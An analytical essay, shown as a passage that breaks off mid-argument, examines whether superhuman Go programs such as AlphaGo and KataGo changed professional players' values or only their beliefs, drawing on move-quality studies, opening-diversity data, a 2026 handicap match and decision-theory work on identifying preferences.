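# What human play after superhuman game AI shows about AI changing human values

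## Why was a board game taken as evidence that AI changes human values?

In June 2018 Henry Kissinger, a former US secretary of state, published *How the Enlightenment Ends*, an essay in The Atlantic about how artificial intelligence (AI) affects human thought and society. One of his examples came from the board game Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Professional players then changed how they play, and Kissinger took AlphaGo's victories as a sign that AI may change human values too. People disagree about whether a game can show this, because the rules of Go fix what counts as winning.

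About three years before the essay, Kissinger was about to skip a session on AI at a conference on transatlantic affairs when a speaker began to describe a program that would soon challenge Go champions. He stayed, and later informal discussions with acquaintances in technology and the humanities made him more worried. His first worry was that AI might produce results nobody intended, as when the chatbot Tay, built for friendly conversation, produced racist messages. The second, which he connected to Go, was that "in achieving intended goals, AI may change human thought processes and human values." The third was that AI might reach its goals and be unable to explain how.

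The worry is that a program can do exactly what its builders asked and change the people around it in the process. Engineers would then have no fault to repair, whereas they can look for one in a chatbot that insults people.

Kissinger argued that before AI took up Go, the game had "varied, layered purposes", because players wanted to win but also to learn strategies that might serve elsewhere in life. In his view, AI plays only to win, and AlphaGo did so with moves that humans had not conceived. He concluded that by learning to win this way, AI "has changed both the game's nature and its impact".

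This argument has a gap. Playing against a program with only one purpose does not by itself change a person's own purposes. A tennis player who practises against a ball machine does not stop caring about fresh air. The argument works only if people take something over from the machine, and several paragraphs later Kissinger suggested how they might. He wrote that games, for humans, are about thinking as well as winning, and that people endanger their own capacity for thought by "either trying to mimic that process ourselves or merely accepting the results". With that step, the argument is at least coherent. On this account, players study the machine because it wins, and they copy it or follow it without understanding it. Because the machine is built only to win, whatever else they used to get out of the game slowly drops away until only winning remains.

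Kissinger's argument makes separate claims about moves, ways of thinking and values, and each needs different evidence. Anyone can check old game records to see whether AlphaGo played moves that humans had not played. Finding out whether players have stopped working things out for themselves would require watching how they study and decide. Finding out whether winning has crowded out the other things people wanted from Go would require learning what players want, and Kissinger quoted no Go player on that point. He had good grounds for the claim about moves but used it to support the other two, which don't follow from it. A player can adopt a machine's opening and still think as hard as ever about what follows, or hand all the thinking to a program and still love the game for the same reasons as before.

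Later writers did not keep the three apart either. *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope* (2021), Marc Rotenberg's review of a later book of Kissinger's, restated the worry as one about AI altering human reasoning, then illustrated it with Kissinger's question about whether children should learn values from algorithms. *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?* (2019), by the philosopher Yuk Hui, disputed the essay's account of history but did not address its use of Go. Kissinger returned to board games in *The Metamorphosis*, a 2019 article in The Atlantic with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. The article described chess experts studying the moves of AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, hoping to improve their own play, and called these studies practical. The larger questions it drew from chess concerned knowledge and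 reality, and it did not claim that chess players had come to want different things.

### How a game of Go is won

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of an empty grid, usually 19 lines by 19. A stone or connected string of stones comes off the board when it loses its last adjacent empty point. The game normally ends when both players pass in succession. The object, according to the American Go Association's *Concise Rules of Go* (1991), is to "end with the greater total number of points". Under one common method of counting, players get a point for every intersection that their stones occupy or surround. White also receives 7½ points to make up for moving second, and the half point rules out a draw.

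Arithmetic decides who wins a game of Go, although Kissinger made it sound like generalship when he described victory as immobilizing the opponent through control of territory. *The game of Go*, by John Tromp and Bill Taylor, reduces the rules to ten numbered statements, the last of which awards the game to the player with the higher score. A computer can apply all ten without making any judgment calls. If players disagree about whether a group of stones could still escape capture, the American Go Association's rules have them resume play until the question is settled.

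Once two players agree on the rules, the win condition determines who has won, and neither a strong player's opinion nor a strong program's evaluation can change the result. People do argue about which rules to adopt, and Taylor made a spirited case for Chinese-style scoring over Japanese.

### What AlphaGo and KataGo compute

A program cannot win at Go by following every line of play to the end, because a typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 turns, compared with about 35 moves and 80 turns in chess. The program therefore needs to judge positions in the middle of a game, and *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) explains how AlphaGo does this.

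The DeepMind team began with human games. They took 30 million positions from an online Go server and trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples by adjusting a large number of numerical weights, to predict the move that a strong human had played. They then had the network play against earlier versions of itself. It received a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and nothing for anything that happened before the end of the game. From further games of self-play a separate network, the value network, learned to predict the winner from the position on the board. (Kissinger's account has the machine learning from the rules alone. That fits the later AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol had human teachers, in a manner of speaking.)

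To choose a move, AlphaGo looked ahead along promising lines of play. At the end of each line, it averaged the value network's prediction with the result of a quick simulated game played to the end, and used that average to update its estimates of the moves that had led there. It searched moves with higher estimates more, then played the move it had visited most often. Using this method, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none in October 2015. It was the first program to beat a professional at the full game without a handicap.

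The match against Lee Sedol followed in Seoul in March 2016. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis wrote that over 200 million people watched it, and he recalled Move 37 of the second game, the play that made the match famous. Professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo.

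The technical name for what the value network estimates is a value function, and the name invites confusion. Silver and colleagues defined it as the expected outcome of the game from a given position, assuming that both sides go on to choose their moves in a specified way:

v(s) = E[z | s]

Here s is the position and z is the result, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. If the player to move has a probability p of winning, the expected result is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so a value of 0.2 means a 60% chance of winning. That 60% applies when the program plays both sides, and a human who takes over the same position may do much worse.

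So the value function is a forecast, and the DeepMind team could score it against the results of games. They trained the value network to reduce the squared error between its predictions and those results. When they first trained it on complete human games, it memorized results instead of learning to judge positions. Its average error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. They then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play, and the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

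A moral value can't be checked this way. Someone who cares about honesty is not predicting anything, so no later event can show the caring to have been inaccurate. The number on the screen also doesn't measure whether winning is worth the trouble, since the same position would get the same number in a title match and in a casual game between friends.

Players who study with a machine today often use KataGo, a free and open-source program introduced in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019). It started from random play, used no human games, and reached superhuman strength after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics processors. Like AlphaGo, it predicts who will win, but it also predicts the final margin in points and which player will own each part of the board.

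Its objective, meaning what its choices are meant to achieve, is slightly different too. Most Go programs that learn by self-play aim only at winning. Wu gave KataGo +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and then added a smaller reward for the margin:

c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

In this formula, x is the final margin, x₀ is the margin the program predicts at the start of its search, b is the width of the board, and c sets how much the margin counts. For most of the main training run, c was 0.4. On a full-sized board, an extra point of margin is then worth at most about 0.013, while an extra percentage point of winning chance is worth 0.02. KataGo will therefore give up a little of its winning chance to gain points, but no more than two-thirds of a percentage point for each extra point.

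That is a small amount, but it bears on Kissinger's premise that AI has only one purpose in Go. KataGo, a program that players learn from, has two. Wu added the second to make it more useful for human game analysis and handicap games. He could have set c to zero without changing Go's win condition.

### Who chose the goal

In the same essay, Kissinger contrasted automation, which reaches objectives that people prescribe, with AI, which "establishes its own objectives". AlphaGo is a poor example of AI doing that. Silver and colleagues wrote that self-play adjusts the network "towards the correct goal of winning games". They chose that goal themselves and encoded it as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and training could not change it. AlphaGo found its own ways of winning, some of them very strange. A program also forms intermediate aims as it plays, such as getting a stone to a point where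 it will matter a hundred moves later. These could be cited in Kissinger's defence, though they are ordinarily called strategy.

Kissinger seems to have dropped the point by 2019, when he and his two co-authors wrote that AI "does not have independently developed intent or goals". Looking back in 2026, Hassabis similarly distinguished finding a new strategy in Go, which AlphaGo had done, from inventing a game as deep and elegant as Go, which he thought true creativity would require.

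The correction weakens the argument from Go less than one might expect, because Kissinger's worry about values started from *intended* goals and a machine with a fixed, narrow purpose. The worry depends on people drifting towards that purpose, whether or not the machine invented it.

### A closed road and a change of heart

Suppose a woman drives to work over a bridge every morning. One day she hears on the radio that the bridge is closed, so she takes the ring road. She wants to arrive on time as much as she did yesterday, but she no longer prefers the bridge because she no longer believes it will get her there. Her preference for the bridge was an instrumental preference, a preference for something as a means. This change is a belief update, because it changed what she takes to be true but not her final values, the things she wants for their own sake.

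Now suppose the bridge is open, but she no longer cares about arriving on time and takes the ring road because it runs past a lake. If she used to value punctuality for its own sake, her values have changed. They would also have changed if she still cared about punctuality but gave it less weight relative to a pleasant drive, since a change in the weights among final values is a change in values.

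The example is a little too simple. Most people want to be on time partly for the sake of something else, such as keeping a job. A driver who learns that her employer never checks the time may stop hurrying without any change in what she ultimately wants, so we need to know why she wanted to be punctual before we can tell whether her values changed. Her route doesn't settle the question either, because both versions of the driver take the ring road. When the bridge reopened, only the driver who had been avoiding the closure would go back to it.

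The main objection to Kissinger is that Go players, like the driver who heard the news about the roads, have only learned better ways to reach a goal they already had. A professional who had always thought a certain move was bad sees AlphaGo win with it and starts to play it, still wanting to win. Silver and colleagues recorded a very small example of a player reconsidering a move. Fan Hui answered one of AlphaGo's moves in an informal game, and in his commentary afterward he preferred another reply, the one AlphaGo had predicted. The win condition stayed the same, and Fan could change his mind about the move without changing his view of what Go is for.

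This objection seems right against any inference from new moves to new values, since better information about a fixed target would also produce strange new moves. It is a weaker reply to what Kissinger said about purposes. The win condition doesn't determine why people play, or how much winning should count against beauty or the pleasure of working something out alone, and those weights could shift while every rule of Go stayed the same. The objection therefore shows that the moves don't support the claim about values, but not that the claim is false.

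It also depends on the game ending with a score. After discussing Go, Kissinger turned to programs that answer people's questions, including questions about the meaning of life, and to the hope that engineers could build in a requirement to be "ethical" or "reasonable". He pointed out that whole academic disciplines exist because people cannot agree on what those words mean, and he asked whether AI should become the arbiter. Two Go players who disagree about a group of stones can settle the question by playing on. There is no equivalent test for ministers who disagree about what a housing policy is for, so if one of them changes her mind after consulting an AI system, we cannot use a score to tell whether she has learned something about housing or has come to want something else.

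## How did human play change once machines were stronger?

Every move of an important professional Go game is written down, which leaves an unusually full record of the players' decisions. Two groups of researchers have analyzed these records on a large scale. Both found that their measures of professional play hardly changed for a long time, then changed abruptly around 2017, when players became able to run strong programs on their own computers.

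### Sixty-six flat years and then a rise

The longest series runs from 1950 to 2021. To build it, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, took more than 5.8 million moves by professionals, looking only at the first 60 moves of each game. They had KataGo choose its own move in every one of those positions, simulating 10,000 game patterns per decision, or about 58 billion in all. They then gave each human move a score, the Decision Quality Index (DQI):

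DQI = 100% − (w_AI − w_human)

Here w_AI is KataGo's estimate of the player's chance of winning after KataGo's preferred move, and w_human is its estimate after the player's actual move. If KataGo's move would have left the player with a 56% chance and the actual move left 53%, the DQI is 97%. The index compares moves from the same position, so a player who is losing badly can still score 100% by choosing the best available move.

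Shin and colleagues took each player's median score for each year and estimated how the same player's scores changed over time, so that an influx of talented newcomers would not look like an improvement in everyone's play. Scores stayed almost flat from 1950 to 2016, then rose substantially after AlphaGo's victory and the release of superhuman programs in 2017. The researchers had expected a gradual rise over the decades, as players built on one another's discoveries.

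They also measured whether players were trying new things. In each game, they found the first move at which the sequence of moves so far matched no earlier game in the database. The Novelty Index is 60 minus the number of that move, so a game that first differs from all earlier games at move 10 scores 50, and one that first differs at move 20 scores 40.

This index tends to fall over time because every year adds games to the database, so players have to go further into a game before they do something nobody has done. The estimated effects of successive years drifted downward for that reason until superhuman AI arrived, then rose sharply. Players had begun to do something new earlier in the game, even though the database of past games had grown.

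A new move can of course be a blunder. To connect novelty with quality, Shin and colleagues fitted a regression to all the moves:

DQI = 0.598 · After − 0.608 · Novel + 0.515 · (After × Novel) + controls

"After" is 1 for moves made after the arrival of superhuman AI and 0 for earlier ones. "Novel" is 1 for the move that first made a game's sequence new and 0 for every other move. The controls allow for differences between players and between early and late moves. Adding up the coefficients gives the average quality of each kind of move, in percentage points of winning chance, compared with an ordinary move before AI:

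| | Before superhuman AI | After superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moves | 0 | +0.598 |
| Novel moves | −0.608 | +0.505 |

The first coefficient, 0.598, is the improvement in ordinary moves. The second, −0.608, is how much worse novel moves used to be than ordinary ones. The third, 0.515, is the extra improvement in novel moves. Novel moves therefore improved by about 1.11 points in total, which left them only about 0.09 points behind ordinary moves.

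An improvement of 0.6 percentage points per move adds up over an opening. Each player makes about 30 of the first 60 moves, so a player now gives away roughly 18 fewer percentage points of winning chance. Opponents have improved too, so the average player is no more likely to win.

The paper's title credits novelty with the improvement, but the regression supports this less than it seems to. Only one move per game counts as novel. The regression gives a gain of 0.598 for ordinary moves and an extra 0.515 for novel ones, so if about one move in 60 is novel, the average gain across all moves is about 0.607. Nearly all of the measured gain came from ordinary moves. Novelty might still have helped indirectly, if players who departed early from known sequences of moves reached positions that they handled better, but the coefficients can't show that. Shin and colleagues left open whether AI improved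 quality by increasing novelty.

### Could players have learned the moves by heart?

A player could raise both indexes by memorizing a program's moves. Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways, mostly by looking only at moves that memorization should not improve.

The simplest check excluded every human move that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of all moves. The quality of the remaining moves still rose after 2016, much as it had in the full set, so players improved even where they did not play KataGo's move. But another program may prefer a different move that is nearly as good, and a player who had memorized that move would be counted here as having departed from the AI.

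Go games also soon reach positions with no recorded precedent. More than half of the novel moves came before move 10, and 99% of opening sequences were new by move 21. After that, a player almost certainly faces a board that nobody has recorded, so they cannot have memorized an answer to it. Shin and colleagues analyzed the games in ten-move blocks and found that play improved in moves 21 to 50 as well as in the first 20. The later improvement is good evidence against the explanation that players memorized answers to whole boards. It is weaker evidence against their having memorized answers to parts of the board, since a new board can contain a familiar corner.

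They then looked at how players replied when an opponent first strayed from KataGo's choices. These replies had also improved, even though someone who had only memorized a line should have struggled at that point.

The last two checks tested whether players' novel moves were copied from AI. Novel moves that differed from KataGo's first choice also began to come earlier in the game, so copying that choice could not explain the whole shift. The researchers also added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the database, dated just before superhuman AI arrived, so that humans who repeated those sequences would no longer get credit for novelty. The trend hardly changed. That sample was a small part of what programs can produce, so it would have included the most popular machine openings but missed rarer ones.

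Shin and colleagues concluded that memorization cannot be the only explanation. They did not estimate how much of the rise it explains, and that would be hard to do with their data because game records don't show how a player arrived at a move.

A small chess experiment tested more directly whether players can learn from a machine. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's neural network for patterns that correspond to ideas about good play. The researchers kept the ideas that another program could learn from examples and that were not already present in human games. Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions based on the same ideas. They did better on the new positions, where they couldn't have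 been recalling the answers. But four players is a very small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the exercise.

### Watching AlphaGo was not enough

In the 71-year series, the turning point falls in 2016 or 2017. Players saw a machine beat one of the best of them in March 2016, but only later got machines of their own to study with. The exact date could therefore help show which of these changed their play.

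*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) had already looked at the two events separately. It used Leela Zero, an open-source program, to score 1.3 million moves played by 357 Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. Its measure, the Human-AI Gap, is the estimated winning chance after the program's move minus the chance after the human's, which is the part of the DQI formula inside the brackets. Players gave up an average of 3.49 percentage points per move, but a minority of large mistakes pulled that average up, and the median was 1.68.

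In the year and a half after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the gap barely changed. It narrowed markedly after Leela Zero came out in October 2017, followed by similar programs and study tools. Nearly all of the improvement was in the first 50 moves. From move 51 to move 140, where the gap was widest, professionals with access to a superhuman program did no better than professionals had done before AlphaGo.

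The two periods differed in what players could see. DeepMind published AlphaGo's games, including 50 it played against itself, but these showed only the moves, and players argued about the reasons for them. With an open-source program and a display tool such as Lizzie, players could load a position from their own games and see several candidate moves, the estimated winning chance for each, and the likely continuation. A player who disagreed could try a different move and watch the estimate drop.

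Shin and colleagues described this as access to the AI's reasoning process, and concluded that people will learn more from AI they can understand than from AI they can only imitate. The description is a bit generous, since the tools display numbers and sequences of moves but give no reasons. The conclusion also goes further than the evidence, because players became able to see more of what the program computed and, at the same time, to consult it at any hour about any position. Unlimited practice against a very strong opponent that showed only its moves might have produced some of the same improvement.

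Unlike the later studies, this one has a comparison group, made up of professionals doing military service. South Korean men must serve 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. While serving, the professionals could play at most about one tournament a month and had neither the time nor the computers to study with the new programs. If something other than AI was improving everyone's play, it should have improved theirs too, but their gap showed no significant change.

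When the researchers compared the two groups directly, they found that after October 2017 the gap fell by 0.278 percentage points more for players with access than for those without it (standard error 0.094), so chance is an unlikely explanation. Between AlphaGo's match and the release of the open-source programs, the corresponding figure was 0.076 (standard error 0.133). That is compatible with no effect, but also with one as large as the later effect, so the comparison with soldiers does not show that players learned nothing from AlphaGo's published games. The evidence for a delay comes mainly from the time trend.

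Soldiers also miss out on ordinary practice, which might have held them back even without AI. To test this, the researchers looked at players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo's match, and found that service had no significant effect on the quality of their moves.

### More alike in the corners

While individual moves improved, the variety of openings shrank. Go games usually begin in the corners, where players have worked out sequences over the centuries, called joseki, that leave both sides about even. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied these sequences in almost 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. They defined a standard pattern as the first eight alternating moves in one quarter of the board, and looked at the first quarter where the players clashed, because stones there affect the rest of the game. They divided the games at February 2017, the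 release date of Leela, the first strong program available to the public.

The old favourite patterns soon disappeared. Four of the five most popular patterns after that date had been rare before it, and the most popular one quickly rose from almost no games to 18.7% of them.

Choi and colleagues measured the loss of variety in two ways. The first is the combined share of the year's four most common patterns. It had stayed between about 8% and 13% for some 15 years, and it rose to as much as 37%. The second, the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, comes from economics, where it measures how far a few firms dominate a market:

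HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

Each s is the share of one pattern in that year's play. The index is the chance that two patterns picked at random from the year's games are the same. It rose from around 0.005 to 0.05, which means professional play went from being about as varied as 200 equally common patterns to about as varied as 20.

Because the index squares each pattern's share, one very popular pattern can dominate it. A pattern with 18.7% of the games contributes 0.035 of the 0.05, so much of the tenfold rise may come from one fashionable sequence. The four-pattern share, which is less sensitive to a single pattern, roughly tripled.

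The strongest players converged most. Choi and colleagues compared the top and bottom tenths of professionals by rating each year. Before 2017 the two groups were about equally varied. By 2021, the ten most popular patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns the top group played and 52.6% of those the bottom group played. In 2003 the same ten had made up 4.02% and 2.48%. The comparison with 2003 somewhat exaggerates the change, since the favourites of 2021 will nearly always look rare in a year that had other favourites, but this doesn't affect the difference between the groups in 2021.

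Choi and colleagues offered two reasons for the difference. The programs show which move is better without explaining why, and the best players are best able to work out the reason and find the right follow-up. The best players also had nobody stronger to learn from before the programs arrived. Both reasons are plausible, though the researchers inferred them from game records and did not observe anyone studying. The first is also hard to reconcile with the 2020 paper's explanation that the programs helped precisely because they made their reasoning visible. Both groups were describing much the same displays, which give a player quite a lot of information, including a candidate move, a percentage and a likely continuation, but leave the player to work out the reason for the move.

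Players also spent less of their thinking time on the standard patterns and more on later stages, where they could not prepare with a program. This suggests that they largely settle the opening at home but have not given up thinking during the game.

Novelty could rise while diversity fell because the two were measured differently. The Novelty Index compares the sequence of moves over the whole board with all earlier games, while Choi and colleagues compared one corner across games from the same year. Suppose that in 2018 half of all professionals open with the same new corner pattern but combine it with different moves elsewhere. Their games would soon differ from all earlier ones, which raises novelty, but half of that year's games would share the same corner pattern, which lowers diversity. Nobody has yet applied both measures to the same games, so it is unclear how much each trend reflects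 the other.

### A program as the judge

Apart from the evidence on Korean soldiers, these findings come from before-and-after comparisons. Choi and colleagues acknowledged that they had no explicit comparison group and relied on the patterns having been stable for years before 2017. A sudden change after years of stability is fairly persuasive, especially when it coincides with the release of tools expected to cause it, but it doesn't rule out the influence of other changes in the same years.

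One such change is cheating. In September 2020, after tournaments had moved online during the COVID-19 pandemic, a 13-year-old professional used a program to beat a much stronger player, and she later confessed. The 2020 study by Shin and colleagues found that she gave up an average of 1.02 percentage points per move over the first 50 moves of that game, compared with 2.35 in the rest of her career. Undetected cases could have raised the scores for 2020 and 2021 a little, but they can't explain a rise that began in 2017, when players mostly competed in person.

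A harder problem is that KataGo and Leela Zero were used to score the moves of people who study with these or similar programs. Players who copy the programs' habits get higher scores whether or not those habits are good. Some of the measured improvement could therefore be a shift towards the moves these programs tend to play, which would help players against other humans less than the scores suggest.

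Still, these programs are much stronger than any human, so their preferences are good evidence about which moves win. The 2020 study also compared winners and losers in games between humans. Across nearly a million moves, winners gave up an average of 3.43 percentage points per move and losers 3.88, so the measure tracks something that helps humans beat other humans. But the difference is small compared with the spread of the scores, and it does not show that the moves players learned from the programs were the ones that won them games.

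Results between humans can't show whether professionals as a group have improved, either. Every game has one winner, so if all professionals improved by the same amount, their records against each other would look the same. An opponent whose strength doesn't depend on what humans have learned would help. KataGo is such an opponent, and the best human player played it in July 2026.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

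Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul between 17 and 21 July 2026. He lost the first and won the other two. The match used a handicap, which PC Gamer's English-language report did not mention in its headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*.

Shin Jin-seo had a handicap in every game, placing two black stones on the board before KataGo made its first move (이, 2026, *'인간이 AI 이겼다' 신진서, 카타고에 역전 우승…공식 2점 접바둑 첫 2연승*, Ilgan Sports). He won the second game by 4½ points and the third by 11½. He had five hours for each game, plus 30 seconds per move once they ran out, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. KataGo ran on four consumer graphics cards.

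A two-stone handicap is a large advantage at this level. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), put Shin Jin-seo's lead at the start of the last game at 18½ points, more than twice White's usual compensation for moving second, and his estimated chance of winning at 99%. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), from the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, gave the lead as about 17 points and reported that KataGo also had to stop computing while Shin was thinking. Lee Sedol and China's Ke Jie played AlphaGo on even terms when they lost to it in 2016 and 2017, respectively.

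The match therefore does not show that a human has caught up with the machines. If the human started both games with the estimated lead of 18½ points, KataGo recovered about 14 points in the second game and about seven in the third. These figures are only a rough guide to strength, because a player who is ahead will often give up a few points to play safely, and a program that is behind may take risks that lose it more points.

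Shin Jin-seo played safe. In the second game he chose a large, well-studied corner sequence, known in Chinese as Mi's flying dagger, which filled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. In the third he avoided fighting and built territory. According to the Guangzhou report, when a program starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, its human opponent assumes it has already found the answer, which affects the human's choices as well as his nerves.

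He lost the first game. If he began it with the same lead, his estimated chance of winning was 99%, but such estimates are calculated as if a program were playing both sides.

The match is a useful check on the studies of move quality because the rules decided who won, regardless of how KataGo would have rated the winning moves. A player who had merely picked up the program's mannerisms would have gained nothing from them.

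But a check on *improvement* also needs an earlier result for comparison, and there is no good one. According to the South Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo, as relayed by Guancha, KataGo had been overwhelmingly successful in earlier two-stone games against professionals. That record makes Shin Jin-seo's two wins in a row remarkable, but we cannot tell from it whether professionals in general have improved or Shin is simply better than those who lost. Lee Sedol also won a two-stone game in the last match of his career, before losing an even game and then the deciding one (The Korea Times, 2021). He was playing a different program, the Korean HanDol, so his result cannot be compared directly with Shin's.

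Three games by one exceptional player are also a very small sample compared with 5.8 million moves. A better test would keep one version of KataGo unchanged, with the same hardware and time limits, and have a broad group of professionals play it every few years to find the handicap at which they win half their games. If that handicap shrank, it would show that the players had become stronger without relying on a program to grade their moves. Nobody ran such a series from 2016 onwards, and it is too late to test professionals as they were in 2015, before any of them had studied with a superhuman program.

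## Do the new moves show new beliefs or new values?

The simplest explanation of the new moves is that players learned which moves win, and decision theory gives this explanation an exact form. Suppose a player values a win at 1 and a loss at 0, and nothing else about the game matters to her. The expected utility of a move is the value of each possible result times its probability, added up:

EU(move) = p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p

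Here p is her estimate of her chance of winning after the move, so she plays the move with the highest p. If she studies with KataGo for an evening and concludes that a corner sequence she had thought was even gives her a 47% chance of winning, she stops playing it, though she values a win as much as before.

Some evidence from the period fits well with the view that players' beliefs changed. After his match with AlphaGo, Lee Sedol said he had wondered "whether the Go moves I ha[d] known were the right ones" (quoted in Shin and colleagues' paper). People talk that way about beliefs they may have got wrong. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) also cites earlier research which found that professional openings changed rapidly after AlphaGo and then stabilized, as we would expect if players were absorbing a batch of new information. But a new taste that spread quickly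 through a small profession could have produced the same pattern.

### An opening that suits the player

Players also enjoy some positions more than others. In an invented example, a player would give up as much as two percentage points of winning chance to play in her own style. Opening A suits her style and opening B doesn't. She thinks each gives her a 50% chance of winning, so she plays A. Then she studies with a program and concludes that A wins only 47% of the time. That is three points less than B, more than she would give up for style, so she switches to B, although she likes A's style as much as ever.

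Now suppose she never turned the program on. She still thinks both openings win half the time, but she has grown tired of the positions A leads to and now likes B's a little more, by 0.01. She again switches to B.

| | Chance with A | Chance with B | Style bonus | Worth of A | Worth of B | She plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% | 0.02 for A | 0.52 | 0.50 | A |
| After a belief update | 47% | 50% | 0.02 for A | 0.49 | 0.50 | B |
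| After a change of taste | 50% | 50% | 0.01 for B | 0.50 | 0.51 | B |

Her choice depends only on the difference in total worth:

d = (p_A − p_B) + b

where b is her style bonus for A, which is negative if she prefers B's style. In both stories d falls from 0.02 to −0.01. New beliefs lowered the bracket by 0.03 in one story, and a new taste lowered b by 0.03 in the other. Anyone who sees only her moves has one equation with two unknowns. Economists call this an identification problem: the data fit more than one explanation, and more data of the same kind would fit all of them equally well.

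Real players are less regular than this, but irregularity doesn't help. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods for inferring what people want from what they do. Many of these methods assume that people usually, but not always, take the better option. With two openings, the standard formula is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/σ))

where σ measures how erratic the player is. If σ is 0.02, she plays A in 73% of her games at the start and in 38% after the change, whichever change it was. A thousand games would let us estimate those percentages quite precisely, and we would still not know how to divide d between belief and taste. How much that matters depends on what one wants the answer for. As *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, someone who only wants to imitate a person's behaviour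 doesn't need the person's true motives, whereas someone who wants to understand the person does.

The style bonus represents a final value only if the player likes the style for its own sake. Many players favour a style because they handle those positions well. Their preference is then instrumental and should be counted as part of their winning chances. A player who gives up sharp fighting after a program refutes her favourite fights may never have valued fighting for its own sake.

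The 2026 study of complexity in Go provides a real example of this ambiguity. It used KataGo's predictions of who will own each point to measure "strategic tension", meaning how strongly the fates of different parts of the board depend on each other. Since AI arrived, professionals have sustained more tightly connected positions, closer to those in the programs' own games. The measure would rise whether professionals believe such positions win, have come to enjoy them, or, as the study's title suggests, have learned to handle them.

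### What Savage's theorem assumes

In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage seemed to have found a way to separate beliefs from values by analyzing choices. In his framework, a person chooses among acts without knowing the actual state of the world, which determines each act's consequence. For a Go player, the acts are moves, the states cover everything she doesn't know about how her opponent will reply, and the consequences are winning and losing. Savage proved that if her preferences among acts obey certain axioms, she chooses as if she were maximizing expected utility, and only one set of probabilities fits her choices.

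In *State-Dependent Utilities*, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane noted that this uniqueness depends on which outcomes we treat as constant, meaning worth the same in every state. Treating different outcomes as constant can produce a different "unique" probability.

The economist Tsakas (2025) illustrates the difficulty with an example. Guillain-Barré syndrome has left a man paralysed, and we want to know how likely his wife thinks he is to recover within a year. We could offer her bets on it, but she loves him, and extra money would mean more to her if he were well. Suppose she thinks he has a 50% chance of recovering, and money would be worth twice as much to her if he did. She will then bet as if the chance were two in three, since (0.5 × 2) / (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) = 2/3. A stranger who thought the chance was two in three and valued money equally either way would make the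 same bets.

In Go, the difficulty arises mainly because players can value the move itself. The player in our example prefers winning with A to winning with B, so her utility depends on what she did as well as on how it turned out. Jean Baccelli calls this act-dependence in *Expected Utility in 3D* and concludes that the standard axioms do not provide a satisfactory behavioural basis for measuring belief. A defender of Savage could treat "winning in my own style" and "winning" as different consequences, but Savage's proof uses preferences among all possible pairings of states with consequences, including an act no Go player can choose, which is to play B and win in the style of A.

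### Holding tastes fixed

Another approach is to assume that either beliefs or values never change. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices, incomes, skills and knowledge.

One of their examples is music. People who hear a lot of good music often come to want more of it, and the economist Alfred Marshall had described this as a strengthening taste. Stigler and Becker instead described the listener as producing "music appreciation" out of listening time, t, and accumulated skill, S:

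M = M(t, S)

As a listener's skill grows, each hour of listening yields more appreciation. The listener therefore consumes more appreciation, without wanting it any more than before relative to other things.

Changes in Go openings can be explained the same way. Months of study teach a player the follow-ups to opening B, so B becomes a better choice for her. Stigler and Becker also argued that a lasting change in circumstances will affect the young more than the old, because older people have built up skills suited to the old conditions and have fewer years left to benefit from new ones. If young professionals turned out to have changed their openings the most, we could not infer that they cared less about tradition.

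Stigler and Becker conceded that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof" and asked readers to judge it by its usefulness. It is a good research policy, because "their tastes changed" is such an easy answer that it can end an inquiry before anyone has found anything out. But the thesis isn't evidence about Go, because an economist who has decided in advance to explain every change without new tastes could do so whether or not AI had changed what players value.

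### A player who wants to lose

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, worked out what behaviour can tell us if we make no such assumptions. Their subject was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to infer what someone wants by watching what they do. They divided a person into a reward function R, which gives how much the person wants each thing, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's good sense, errors and biases. The person's behaviour, π, is what the planner produces from the reward function:

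π = p(R)

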